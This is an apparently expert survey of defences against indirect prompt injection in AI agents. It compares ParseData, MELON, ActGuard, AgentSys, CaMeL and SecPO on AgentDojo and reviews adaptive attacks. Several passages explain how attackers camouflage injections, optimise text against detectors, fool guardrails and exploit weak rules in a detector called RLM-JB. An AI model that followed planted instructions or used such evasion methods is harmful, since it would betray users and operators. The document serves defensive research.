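Tool results often contain more than the agent needs. An assistant that looks up a colleague's email address may get a whole contact record, with a comment field in which an attacker could plant an instruction. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, remove the surplus with a procedure called ParseData:

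1. When the agent decides to call a tool, a model lists the data it expects back, the format of each item and any limits on its value. An age, for instance, should be between 0 and 120.
2. The tool runs.
3. The model extracts the listed items from the result and writes "None" for any it can't find.
4. The agent receives only the extracted items.

The office assistant needs little more than file names, dates and invoice numbers to file the invoices. Step 3 removes the outsider's request, so no model has to recognise it as an attack. The summary is harder because it needs the body of every message, including the outsider's.

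For long passages like these, Yu and colleagues add a step called CheckTool, which gives the tool result to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If the supplier thread makes the model try to email the outside address, CheckTool flags the thread as suspect. It can then reject the whole thread, or tell the model which tool it tried to call and have it delete the words that prompted the call.

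PromptArmor asks a model whether a text contains an injection, whereas CheckTool tests whether a model acts on the text. CheckTool therefore counts a polite, well-camouflaged request as an attack if the model acts on it. It might also flag an innocent request, such as a supplier asking for confirmation of a delivery date.

Yu and colleagues tested both steps on AgentDojo with three open models. The table shows two of them, with the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack and the success rate of the strongest attack, which poses as an important message from the user:

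| Defence | GPT-oss-120B, tasks completed | GPT-oss-120B, attack success | Qwen3-32B, tasks completed | Qwen3-32B, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 26.5% | 83.5% | 29.8% |
| ParseData | 54.6% | 4.5% | 63.9% | 2.0% |
| ParseData, with the conversation so far | 52.6% | 3.6% | 72.2% | 1.2% |
| CheckTool | 53.6% | 2.4% | 42.3% | 2.1% |
| ParseData, then CheckTool | 48.5% | 0.5% | 45.4% | 0.1% |

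The combination stopped nearly every attack, but Qwen3-32B completed only 44 of the 97 tasks, down from 81. Most of that loss came from CheckTool. According to Yu and colleagues, models that reason more are more likely to mistake ordinary data for a trigger and delete something the task needs. For Qwen3-32B, parsing with the conversation so far seems better, since the agent completed 70 tasks and attack success stayed close to 1%.

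Yu and colleagues don't report their method's overhead, but their procedure implies two extra model calls for each tool result that ParseData handles, one to list the data and one to extract it. CheckTool adds one more, or two if it has to delete something.

### Running the agent without the user's task

CheckTool can raise an alarm over an instruction that the agent would have ignored. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing two runs of the agent, one with the user's task and one without it. An ordinary action depends on the user's task, while a hijacked one depends mostly on the attacker's text. If the agent proposes the same action in both runs, something in the text probably prompted it.

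At each step, MELON works as follows:

1. The agent proposes its next tool calls as usual.
2. In a second run, the same model gets the same tool results, but a neutral prompt replaces the user's task. It tells the model to summarise the content and follow any instructions in it.
3. MELON stores the tool calls from the second run and compares them with the agent's proposal. If any two are similar enough, it stops the agent before the call goes out.

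MELON has to store the calls because the two runs can reach the injected instruction at different times. The office assistant may file all the invoices before it turns to the outsider's request, while in the second run it has no invoices to file and proposes the email at once. MELON compares only the recipients of two emails, since the wording will often differ. If the assistant ignores the outsider's request, the suspicious email appears only in the second run, nothing matches, and the work continues.

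Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo's 629 attack cases with three models and four attacks. It kept average attack success below 1.3% for every model. These are the results for GPT-4o against the "important message" attack:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 54.1% | 51.0% |
| MELON | 68.0% | 32.9% | 1.0% |
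| MELON, with the user's task repeated | 76.3% | 52.5% | 1.3% |

MELON ends the run when it detects an attack, so the user's task fails too. Repeating the user's task after every tool result makes the agent follow fewer injections, so MELON has to stop fewer runs. MELON's second run roughly doubles the number of model calls, but it can happen in parallel with the first, so it adds little delay.

MELON also stopped 9 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, for example by paying a bill into the account printed on it. Zhu and colleagues argue that these tasks carry real risks and that stopping them was not an error. They have a point, because a forged bill would look the same, but many people would want an office assistant to pay genuine bills.

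The paper's title calls the defence provable, which refers to a version that averages the results of n different neutral prompts. If the average similarity score for clean actions is μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the probability of a false alarm is at most

exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

A similar bound applies to missed attacks. With 100 prompts and a gap of 0.2 between θ and μ, the bound is about 0.03%, but this would take 100 extra runs for every action. The bound also assumes that errors are independent across runs, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same thread each time. The main experiments used a single neutral prompt, so the proof has little bearing on the results in the table.

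### From the action back to the text

MELON can detect that something in the thread hijacked the agent, but it doesn't identify the message responsible. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, start from the proposed action, look for the passage that prompted it, and remove only that passage:

1. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also names one to three tools it expects to use next.
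2. Before the next action runs, ActGuard checks whether its tool is on that list. An unexpected tool is allowed, but it changes how ActGuard investigates.
3. ActGuard cuts the earlier tool results into chunks of 80 to 180 characters. If the tool is unexpected, it retrieves the five chunks most relevant to the action as a whole. It then keeps those that made the agent more likely to choose that tool.
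4. If the tool is expected, ActGuard retrieves the five chunks that best match the action's arguments, such as an address or a link.
5. A verifier, which is another language model, reads these chunks and their neighbours together with the user's request and the proposed action. It decides which chunks contain an injection.
6. ActGuard masks those chunks, and the agent chooses again. The new action goes through the same audit, with at most two repairs per action.

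The test for an unexpected tool compares it with the most plausible tool on the list:

advantage(H) = log p(chosen tool | H) − log p(expected tool | H)

score(s) = advantage(H) − advantage(H without s)

H is the agent's history, s is one chunk, and each log probability is an average over the tokens in the tool's name. A positive score means the chunk pushed the agent towards the unexpected tool. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, estimates the probabilities, so the method also works when the agent's own model is closed.

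Suppose the office assistant has just saved one invoice and its expected next step is to save another, but it proposes an email to an outside address. ActGuard would probably retrieve the chunk containing the outsider's request, which mentions both the invoices and the address. Removing that chunk makes the assistant much less likely to call the email tool, so ActGuard sends the chunk to the verifier. If the verifier detects the injection, ActGuard masks it and the assistant goes back to filing.

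Recursive screening judges every chunk before the agent acts. ActGuard would cut the earlier 400,000-character thread into at least 2,200 chunks, but its verifier would judge at most 15 of them in one audit. Its false alarms should therefore depend more on how many actions the agent takes than on how much it reads.

Starting from the action may also help against split payloads, because the agent has already combined the parts by the time it proposes an action. ActGuard can trace the address in a proposed email back to the message that introduced it, however far that message is from the request. The verifier might still receive only a harmless statement about an address, and Wang, Gu and colleagues did not test payloads split across distant messages.

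ActGuard still has to judge text, because its verifier must recognise the injection once the search has found it. With GPT-5-mini as the verifier, 87.5% of the flagged chunks were malicious, and the agent completed 47.5% of tasks under attack. With GPT-4o-mini, those figures fell to 69.0% and 24.0%. The verifier's prompt also includes all the earlier tool results, so a very long thread could bring back some dilution.

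The main test used AgentDyn, the benchmark with helpful third-party instructions. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on its 60 clean tasks and 560 attack cases:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 35.4% | 51.1% |
| Sandwiching | 50.0% | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| PIGuard | 16.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| ActGuard | 48.3% | 47.5% | 2.1% |

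PIGuard stopped slightly more attacks, but the agent could do little useful work with it. ActGuard's search by argument contributed most to its security. Without that search, attack success on one part of the benchmark rose from 3.0% to 24.5%, because many attacks use a tool the agent was going to use anyway.

ActGuard increased token costs by about 26% and nearly doubled the time per task, from 54 to 106 seconds. The paper reports these figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the success rates listed beside them match the GPT-4o-mini results, so it is unclear which model the cost and time figures describe.

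Action checks have also done well outside simulations. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran an agent with working email and chat accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of 169 attacks succeeded, depending on which of five models the agent used. They then gave the GPT-5.3-Codex agent a filter for incoming text and a check that allows each tool call, blocks it or sends it to a human. Together these stopped every attack before it reached its goal, and interrupted 1% of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. They tailored this defence to their benchmark, so it may do worse against other attacks.

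### Keeping the thread away from the main agent

In AgentSys, built by Wen and colleagues, the main agent never reads the supplier thread. When it calls the email tool, it declares which fields it wants back, such as a summary and a list of invoice numbers with their file names. A separate worker agent receives the thread, the list of fields and a record of earlier tool calls. The worker returns the completed fields, and the system then discards everything else the worker read.

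This resembles ParseData, but an AgentSys worker can also call tools, for instance to open an attachment. If a call would have side effects, such as sending an email, a validator first compares it with the user's request. If the validator rejects the call, a model deletes anything in the thread that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again, up to a limited number of retries.

The outsider's text therefore can't stay in the main agent's context and influence one decision after another. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, this separation did most of the work:

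| Version of AgentSys | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Separate workers only | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| Validator and deletion only | 62.5% | 8.6% |
| Separate workers, instructions always deleted | 50.9% | 0.2% |
| Full system | 64.4% | 0.8% |

Deleting every apparent instruction gave the lowest attack success but removed information the agent needed. The full system deletes text only after the validator rejects a call, which let the agent complete more of the user's tasks. It used 3.25 million tokens, about four times as many as the undefended agent.

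AgentSys has two gaps that matter for the office assistant. The first is that the main agent accepts any reply in valid JSON, so the software doesn't enforce the declared fields. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct reply can contain the outsider's words, because a summary is free text. The second gap is that the validator checks only the workers' tool calls. If the outsider's request gets into the summary and the main agent obeys it, nothing in AgentSys will stop the email.

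### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, closes that route by fixing the plan before any model reads the thread. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts the values that the plan needs.
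3. An interpreter runs the plan. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and the labels follow the value wherever it goes.
4. Before each tool call, a rule written in ordinary code examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

For the office assistant, the plan might be to fetch the thread, have the quarantined model summarise it and list the invoices, save the files and show the summary. No step sends an email. The outsider's request may fool the quarantined model into returning a misleading value, but that model can't add a step to the plan.

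A misleading value can still do damage if the plan uses it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the invoices to an accountant whose address is somewhere in the thread. The plan now legitimately includes an email, and the outsider can try to substitute his own address. Because the label marks the address as untrusted, a rule can block the email or require the user to confirm it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) analyses a similar example in a formal model of agents. It proves that changes to untrusted data can't affect any value the system treats as trusted. The guarantee concerns where a value came from, not whether it is correct. If the accountant's real address and the outsider's forged one both came from the thread, they would carry the same label, so a rule based on that label would block both or allow both.

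CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, finds some of these conflicts before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a diagram of possible steps and uses a model checker, a program that examines every path through the diagram. For example, if a rule required a trusted recipient for every message, a plan that took the address from the thread would fail. The privileged model could then use the failing path to write a better plan. The diagram simplifies loops, so the checker can reject some safe plans.

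No attack succeeded against CaMeL in tests by Wen and colleagues or by Wang, Gu and colleagues, but both groups found that it made the agent much less useful. With CaMeL and GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 30.0% of clean AgentDojo tasks in one study and 24.7% in the other. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports 67%. The model probably explains much of the difference, since CaMeL needs the model to write a correct program and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. Current models write much better programs and should complete more tasks.

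Better programming will help less when the right plan depends on what the agent reads. On AgentDyn, CaMeL completed none of the 60 clean tasks with any of three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 2026. Wang, Gu and colleagues also found that plans for the whole task matched what agents went on to do in only 10% to 16% of clean cases, whereas predictions of the next tool matched in 59% to 72%. CaMeL is therefore best suited to routine jobs, such as filing invoices, whose steps are known from the start.

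Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, track the flow of data without fixing the agent's plan in advance. As the agent works, their system builds a graph of what each action depends on and checks the graph before every tool call. They report an attack success rate of 3% on AgentDojo and a loss of about 1% in completed tasks.

### Comparing the results

Two sets of tests ran several of these defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, one for the AgentSys paper and one for the ActGuard paper:

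| Defence | Tests run for | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | AgentSys | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| MELON | AgentSys | 57.6% | 17.4% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | AgentSys | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentSys | AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| None | ActGuard | 67.0% | 36.6% | 33.9% |
| CaMeL | ActGuard | 24.7% | 23.7% | 0.0% |
| ActGuard | ActGuard | 68.0% | 59.9% | 0.4% |

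All four defences kept attack success below 1%, so they differ mainly in how much work the agent could still do. AgentSys and ActGuard look best on that measure, but each scored highest in tests run by its own developers. The undefended agent's results under attack also differ by 12 points between the two sets of tests, so the table can't show which defence is better.

CaMeL used the most tokens of any option in the AgentSys tests, 6.09 million compared with 0.82 million for the undefended agent. This may be partly because CaMeL writes and runs code, and can go through repeated repairs when something blocks it.

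### When the answer itself is wrong

Suppose that instead of seeking the invoices, the outsider falsely claims in the thread that the company agreed by phone to pay a disputed charge. The user asks for a summary, and the assistant reports the charge as settled.

None of the defences in this section is built to keep a false statement out of a summary. ParseData passes the statement on because the summary needs it. CheckTool and MELON have no suspicious tool call to detect, and ActGuard has no action to trace. In AgentSys, the worker puts the false statement into the summary field that the main agent asked it to fill. CaMeL carries out the right plan and tool calls but still shows the user a false summary.

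This weakness accounts for most of the attacks that MELON missed. Of the 66 missed attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined, 48 (73%) reached their goal through the agent's written reply, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive. Most of the others involved tool calls that differed between the two runs, often because one run reused a result that the other fetched again.

MELON can't fix this simply by also comparing the written replies. When Zhu and colleagues compared whole responses instead of only tool calls, attack success rose from 1.0% to 17.3%. The replies from two runs can describe the same malicious call in very different words, so the comparison found fewer matches.

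Pai's camouflaged payloads were also meant to produce a wrong conclusion. AgentDojo mostly tests whether an attacker can trigger an unauthorised action, so a low attack success rate there is weak evidence that an agent's summaries are reliable.

A false statement can also corrupt an action that the user did ask for. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a doctor. The agent looks up the doctor's email address and finds a false one planted by an attacker. Their defence does not detect the attack because the agent makes the payment with the correct tool. CaMeL's labels could block the payment, but they would also block a payment to a genuine address from the same source.

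ActGuard could trace a bank account number to the message it came from, but a forged number on an otherwise ordinary bill would probably still pass. The verifier's instructions list payment details in a bill as an example of harmless content, because an agent needs them to pay it.

Tallam and Miller point out that an agent's summary can pass a planted instruction on to the user, who may then carry it out. They suggest scanning the agent's final answer for suspicious links, attempts to override instructions and contradictions with the task. This might catch a repeated instruction, but it would miss the claim about the phone call, which contains none of these signs.

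Catching a false claim requires comparing it with a source the attacker doesn't control. For a payment, software could check the account number in the thread against the company's supplier records. In a summary, the assistant could name the sender of each important claim. The user would then see that only the outsider mentioned a phone call, and could ask the colleague who supposedly took it.

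## Do these defences hold when the attacker adapts?

Most of the results so far come from fixed test sets, where researchers run each attack once against a defence and count the successes. Real attackers can try again. In an adaptive attack, they take the defence into account and change their text after each failure until something works. Defences usually do far worse under these conditions, although one recent training method has held up much better than the rest. Nobody seems to have published an adaptive test of RLM-JB, so the best guide to its robustness is how similar defences have fared.

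### Why a fixed test set overstates a defence

Suppose a detector misses 2% of an attacker's messages, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n messages gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If each message had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 18% for ten messages and 87% for a hundred. In practice the attempts are not independent. Attempts at some goals always fail, which helps the defender, but the attacker can also learn from failures.

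In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured the effect of giving the attacker ten attempts. They used 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. A language model wrote and revised the attacks, which were jailbreaks in the user's message rather than injections. The layered defence in the table marks the user's message as data, reminds the model of its safety rules, and then has the model review its own answer in a fresh context.

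| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed test | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed test | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

If each of ten attempts on Qwen had an independent 9.7% chance of success, the layered defence would have been beaten 64% of the time. The actual rate was 45.0%, which suggests that some requests are much harder than others. On Llama, the safety reminder and spotlighting looked equally good in the fixed test, but spotlighting was about twice as easy to beat when the attacker adapted.

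Most of the increase came from repeated attempts. In a sample of 100 requests on Qwen, the fixed test beat the layered defence on 11. The adaptive attacker beat it on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed, and on 48 when it could read the model's replies. Hiding a detector's verdicts from email senders is sensible, but it probably won't stop an attacker who can keep sending emails.

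### The Attacker Moves Second

The best-known adaptive test comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. These included prompts that remind a model of its task, models trained to resist attacks, four detectors, and two defences that hide part of their test from the attacker.

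The automated attacks all repeat the same loop. A program proposes candidate texts, scores how close each one brings the defended system to doing what the attacker wants, keeps the best and uses them to propose better ones. For AgentDojo, one language model wrote the candidates and another helped score them, with a limit of 800 attempts per case. When the target was a detector, the search also received the detector's confidence score.

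These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The attack figures come from 80 AgentDojo cases, and the last column counts only the cases in which the search succeeded:

| Defence | User tasks completed, no attack | Success of a standard attack | Success of the search | Median attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
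| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI's classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google's detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard held up best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it, so some of its resistance may come from blocking too much. Nasr and colleagues doubt that a detector would remain even partially robust at a threshold that gave an acceptable number of false alarms.

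Even an undefended model can look safe on a fixed test. The standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases.

MELON, which looks for tool calls that the agent also proposes without the user's task, did little better than the detectors. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON. By chance, it found text that triggered the malicious call only when the user's task was present, so MELON had nothing to match. Given a description of MELON's design, the search succeeded in 95% of cases. DataSentinel, which checks whether a model still repeats a secret key, failed in every case tested. The attacking model, trained with reinforcement learning, found text that passed the key check and still redirected the protected model to another task.

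Many of the texts that got past the detectors contained nothing obviously harmful and no order to ignore the user. They presented the attacker's action as a normal part of the job, much like the camouflaged payloads described earlier. Unless it had more context, a detector could hardly flag such texts without also flagging a lot of ordinary mail.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Most submissions failed. Against MELON, between 0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the agent's model, but that still produced 69 successful attacks. Participants and the search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. Together, the participants succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. The participants had an advantage because there were hundreds of them and the search was run only once. The best individual to attempt all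 29 succeeded in 75%.

These tests also favoured the attacker by letting participants watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which an outsider who emails a company can't do. Nasr and colleagues follow the convention in security research that a defence should hold even against someone who knows how it works. That is the right standard for a claim of robustness, but the resulting percentages don't predict how often attacks on a real mailbox will succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

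They left out CaMeL and other defences that fix the agent's plan in advance. In most of the chosen cases, no wording could have made the attack succeed against such a plan. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports checks that don't depend on a model's judgement. Its adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defended set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary code that checked each response before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The test probably favoured a filter, because software can search for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise an improper request for invoices.

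### How PromptArmor's developers tested it

Shi and colleagues report that PromptArmor, which has a language model find and delete injections, is robust to adaptive attacks. They tested it by running AgentVigil against GPT-4.1 agents protected by PromptArmor. AgentVigil generates attack templates and refines them according to how often they succeed. The five best templates achieved only 0.34% of the attackers' goals, even though a goal counted as achieved if any one template worked.

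The search may have failed to find good attacks. Against agents with no defence, the same five templates achieved 37.0% of goals, compared with 54.5% for AgentDojo's four standard templates and 70.5% for templates that AgentVigil had developed without PromptArmor in place. A template also has to work across many tasks, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search tailored its text to each case.

A search that almost never succeeds provides little information about how to improve it. *RAISED* (2026) describes this problem with PISmith, a method that trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. For most combinations of model and defence, PISmith's reward stayed at zero throughout. *RAISED* therefore makes no claim of adaptive robustness, because a failed search is not evidence for it. In the original tests, reported in *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), the method did find successful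 attacks on leading defences across 13 benchmarks. PromptArmor's result is best read as showing that one fairly weak method failed to break it, which does not settle whether it is robust.

### Training on adaptive attacks

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. Its method, a modified version of the earlier Meta-SecAlign, trains the agent's own model to ignore injections, so it needs no separate detector.

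The first change is to train on stronger attacks. For each training example, an attacking model proposes eight versions of an injected instruction. The model being trained responds to each, a judge scores the responses, and the best version becomes the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trains on the strongest injection found.

The second change concerns the reference model. Training of this kind teaches a model to prefer a good answer, which follows the user, over a bad one, which follows the injection. It also keeps the model close to a reference so that it doesn't lose its other abilities. Meta-SecAlign's reference is the undefended model's response to the injected text, which is often to obey. SecPO instead uses the undefended model's response to the same text without the injection. Its training minimises

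−log σ(β · [log(p(good | injected) / u(good | clean)) − log(p(bad | injected) / u(bad | clean))])

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, u is the probability that the undefended model gives it, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Meta-SecAlign's formula has "injected" in all four places. The substitution gives more weight to examples where the injection influences the undefended model most.

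With Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, the results were:

| Measure | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Attack success, 1,838 fixed attacks on agents in 12 fields | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| User tasks completed, AgentDojo | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| User tasks completed, AgentDyn | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |

The AgentDojo search follows Nasr and colleagues' method, which differs from the one used in training. All three models had the user's task repeated after the untrusted text. The 8.8% result is 7 of 80 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%, but the gap between SecPO and Meta-SecAlign is far too large to be chance. Both changes contributed to the gap. In a test on simpler text tasks, training on stronger attacks reduced adaptive success from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new reference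 reduced it to 13.3%.

SecPO also raised the median number of attempts needed for a successful attack from 53 to 96. The median cost rose from $2.56 to $13.20, which would still be a small expense for someone who wants a company's invoices.

The attacks that still worked mostly presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In more than half of the successful attacks in the 12-field test, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong. Chen, Peng and colleagues don't consider prompt injection solved. Their method assumes the agent knows which text is untrusted, and it doesn't reliably teach a model to follow only the outside instructions the user has authorised. It also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model has to rely on the developer to do similar training.

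### Tests on web agents

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that browse websites by looking at screenshots. The attacks were pop-ups with ordinary-looking notices whose buttons led to a malicious page or download. A language model revised each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. The attacks' average success rate was about 92% both across 10 defences for one type of agent and across 11 for another.

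Much of that 92% has little to do with adaptation, because the original pop-ups already succeeded about 90% of the time against undefended agents, which ran on a small open model. Most of the defences barely lowered that rate. Adaptation had a clearer effect on SnapGuard, a detector that had blocked most of the original pop-ups. For agents that also read the page's list of buttons and fields, attack success against SnapGuard rose from 15.9% to 80.6% after the attacker adapted.

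Retraining a detector on the attacks worked much less well for Zhang, Zhong and colleagues than training the agent did in SecPO. They retrained one detector on their original attack pages, and it then stopped every attack on those pages. But its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other, apparently because it had learned to flag pop-ups in general.

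An attacker who can't experiment on a company's agent may be able to practise on another one. Pop-ups developed against the first model succeeded, unchanged, 84% to 95% of the time against agents running on two others. In Bayoumi and colleagues' tests, by contrast, only 7% of the jailbreaks that beat a defended Qwen also worked when replayed once against Llama behind the same defence. The web agents were already easy targets, so the pop-up figures may overstate how well attacks transfer to a more resistant system.

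### Attacks on the detector itself

A detector that uses a language model also has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can target the detector as well as the agent. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) shows that an attacker can get a guardrail to judge a harmless passage the attacker supplies instead of the harmful request it is supposed to check. For each of five guardrails, at least one version of the attack got more than 93% of normally flagged requests through. Telling a guardrail to ignore instructions in the text it was judging did not stop the attack.

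Kanwat then retrained one guardrail so that its score for a whole text would be at least as high as the original guardrail's score for the most harmful part:

score(whole text) ≥ highest score of any part

This training reduced attack success from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6% on versions of the attack it hadn't included. A search with access to the guardrail's scores still got past it on 47 of 50 requests. In 26 of those 47 cases, the search also found ordinary harmless text that had the same effect, so much of the remaining weakness isn't specific to this attack.

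Kanwat's training target resembles the rule in recursive screening that flags the whole input if any chunk is malicious. Under that rule, a harmless passage in one chunk can't cancel the verdict on another. But the rule doesn't stop a harmless passage from masking a malicious one in the same chunk.

### Where RLM-JB is exposed

Shavit acknowledges that the evaluation didn't include attackers who optimise directly against the detector. Since Silverfort has published the code, an attacker could run a private copy and practise against it without anyone noticing.

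Against an injection that fits into one chunk, RLM-JB is about as robust as a single worker reading one short text, despite its many model calls. In a thread of 334 chunks, usually only one worker judges the injection, and the other 333 read harmless text. The attacker therefore needs only one mistake, from a worker that doesn't know the user's task. The rest of the pipeline can weaken the defence further.

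The first weak point is the worker, because the hostile text it reads may take control of it. A worker should therefore have no tools and no access to company data, so that the worst it can do is return a wrong verdict. Its output should also have a fixed format that ordinary code can check, such as one label from a short list and a number. RLM-JB's workers also write a free-text explanation, which could contain the attacker's words. The software can log this explanation for a human but shouldn't pass it to the agent. If a final model reads sentences the workers have copied out, as suggested earlier for split payloads, it needs the same restrictions because it is also reading hostile text.

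RLM-JB counts unreadable replies as safe, which is more dangerous when the attacker adapts. An attacker can get text past a worker by disrupting its reply, which may well be easier than getting it to classify the text as harmless, and could deliberately search for text that does this. That makes it more important to treat unreadable replies as suspicious, as suggested earlier.

The root model creates a different risk, because the software runs code that the model may have written after reading untrusted text. Shavit's design runs this code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The sandbox should have no internet access, passwords or company files, and should connect to the outside only to call a worker. But Chen, Peng and colleagues point out that sandboxes have failed in practice.

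Even a perfect sandbox protects the company's systems but not the screening verdict. Code that labels every chunk safe does no damage inside the sandbox, but it lets the attack through. The fixed code suggested earlier would avoid both problems.

The easiest target may be the rule that clears a flagged message if it looks like a report. An attacker can imitate a report, and the published code may reveal which signs the rule looks for. A successful imitation could override any number of correct verdicts. A safer design would never let attacker-controlled text clear a flagged message. The rule could instead send the message to a human, with a note that it may be a news article or security report.

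Testing these weaknesses wouldn't be very expensive. Chen, Peng and colleagues can run their adaptive attack on 80 AgentDojo cases, with 800 attempts each, for less than $200 using inexpensive models. Testing RLM-JB would cost more, since each attempt requires many worker calls. But if only the attacker's paragraph changes between attempts, the test software can reuse the verdicts on the other chunks. For threads of 28 chunks, that would reduce worker calls from about 1.8 million to about 66,000.

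### A theoretical limit on filters

Better engineering can fix some of these weaknesses, but there is a mathematical limit on what filters can do. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that if certain cryptographic puzzles exist, there are language models for which no filter can both run much faster than the model and tell adversarial prompts from innocent ones.

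The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and makes the puzzle look like an innocent prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and then follows the instruction, but a much faster filter has to decide before it can detect the instruction. The filter can't reject every prompt, because the theorem requires it to accept innocent ones with high probability.

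The theorem concerns models built specially for the proof. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that these models' behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. The theorem doesn't show that existing models are vulnerable in this way, or that filters fail against most attacks.

The theorem also doesn't cover a screen that uses as much computation as the agent. Ball and colleagues see little point in such a screen, because anyone with a trustworthy filter that powerful could use it instead of the untrusted model. That objection is weaker for prompt injection, where the operator usually trusts the model but not the text, so it can make sense to run the same model twice, once to check an email and once to act on it, as Shi and colleagues did with GPT-4.1.

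Recursive screening may still be subject to the limit even if it uses more total computation than the agent. The standard time-lock puzzle has to be solved one step at a time, so hundreds of workers running briefly in parallel would be no closer to solving it than one. At least one worker would need to see the whole puzzle and have about as much time as the agent.

Ball and colleagues also prove versions that cover much slower filters, but these assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. Another of their theorems applies to filters on a model's output when it is hard to judge whether that output is harmful. Some checks on an agent's actions avoid that difficulty. For example, ordinary code can check whether an email is going to an approved address, however well the attacker has hidden the instruction that prompted it.

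## What does screening cost in real use?

Most test sets for detectors contain many attacks, but a real mailbox contains very few, so most alarms there are false even when the detector is good. The operator also spends time and money on every harmless message the detector reads, and has to decide what the agent should do after an alarm.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a detector has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 2%, the figures for RLM-JB with GPT-5.2. If a share q of all inputs are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

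0.98q / (0.98q + 0.02(1 − q))

For 100,000 inputs, this gives:

| How common attacks are | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 980 of 1,000 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 of 100 | 1,998 | 5% |
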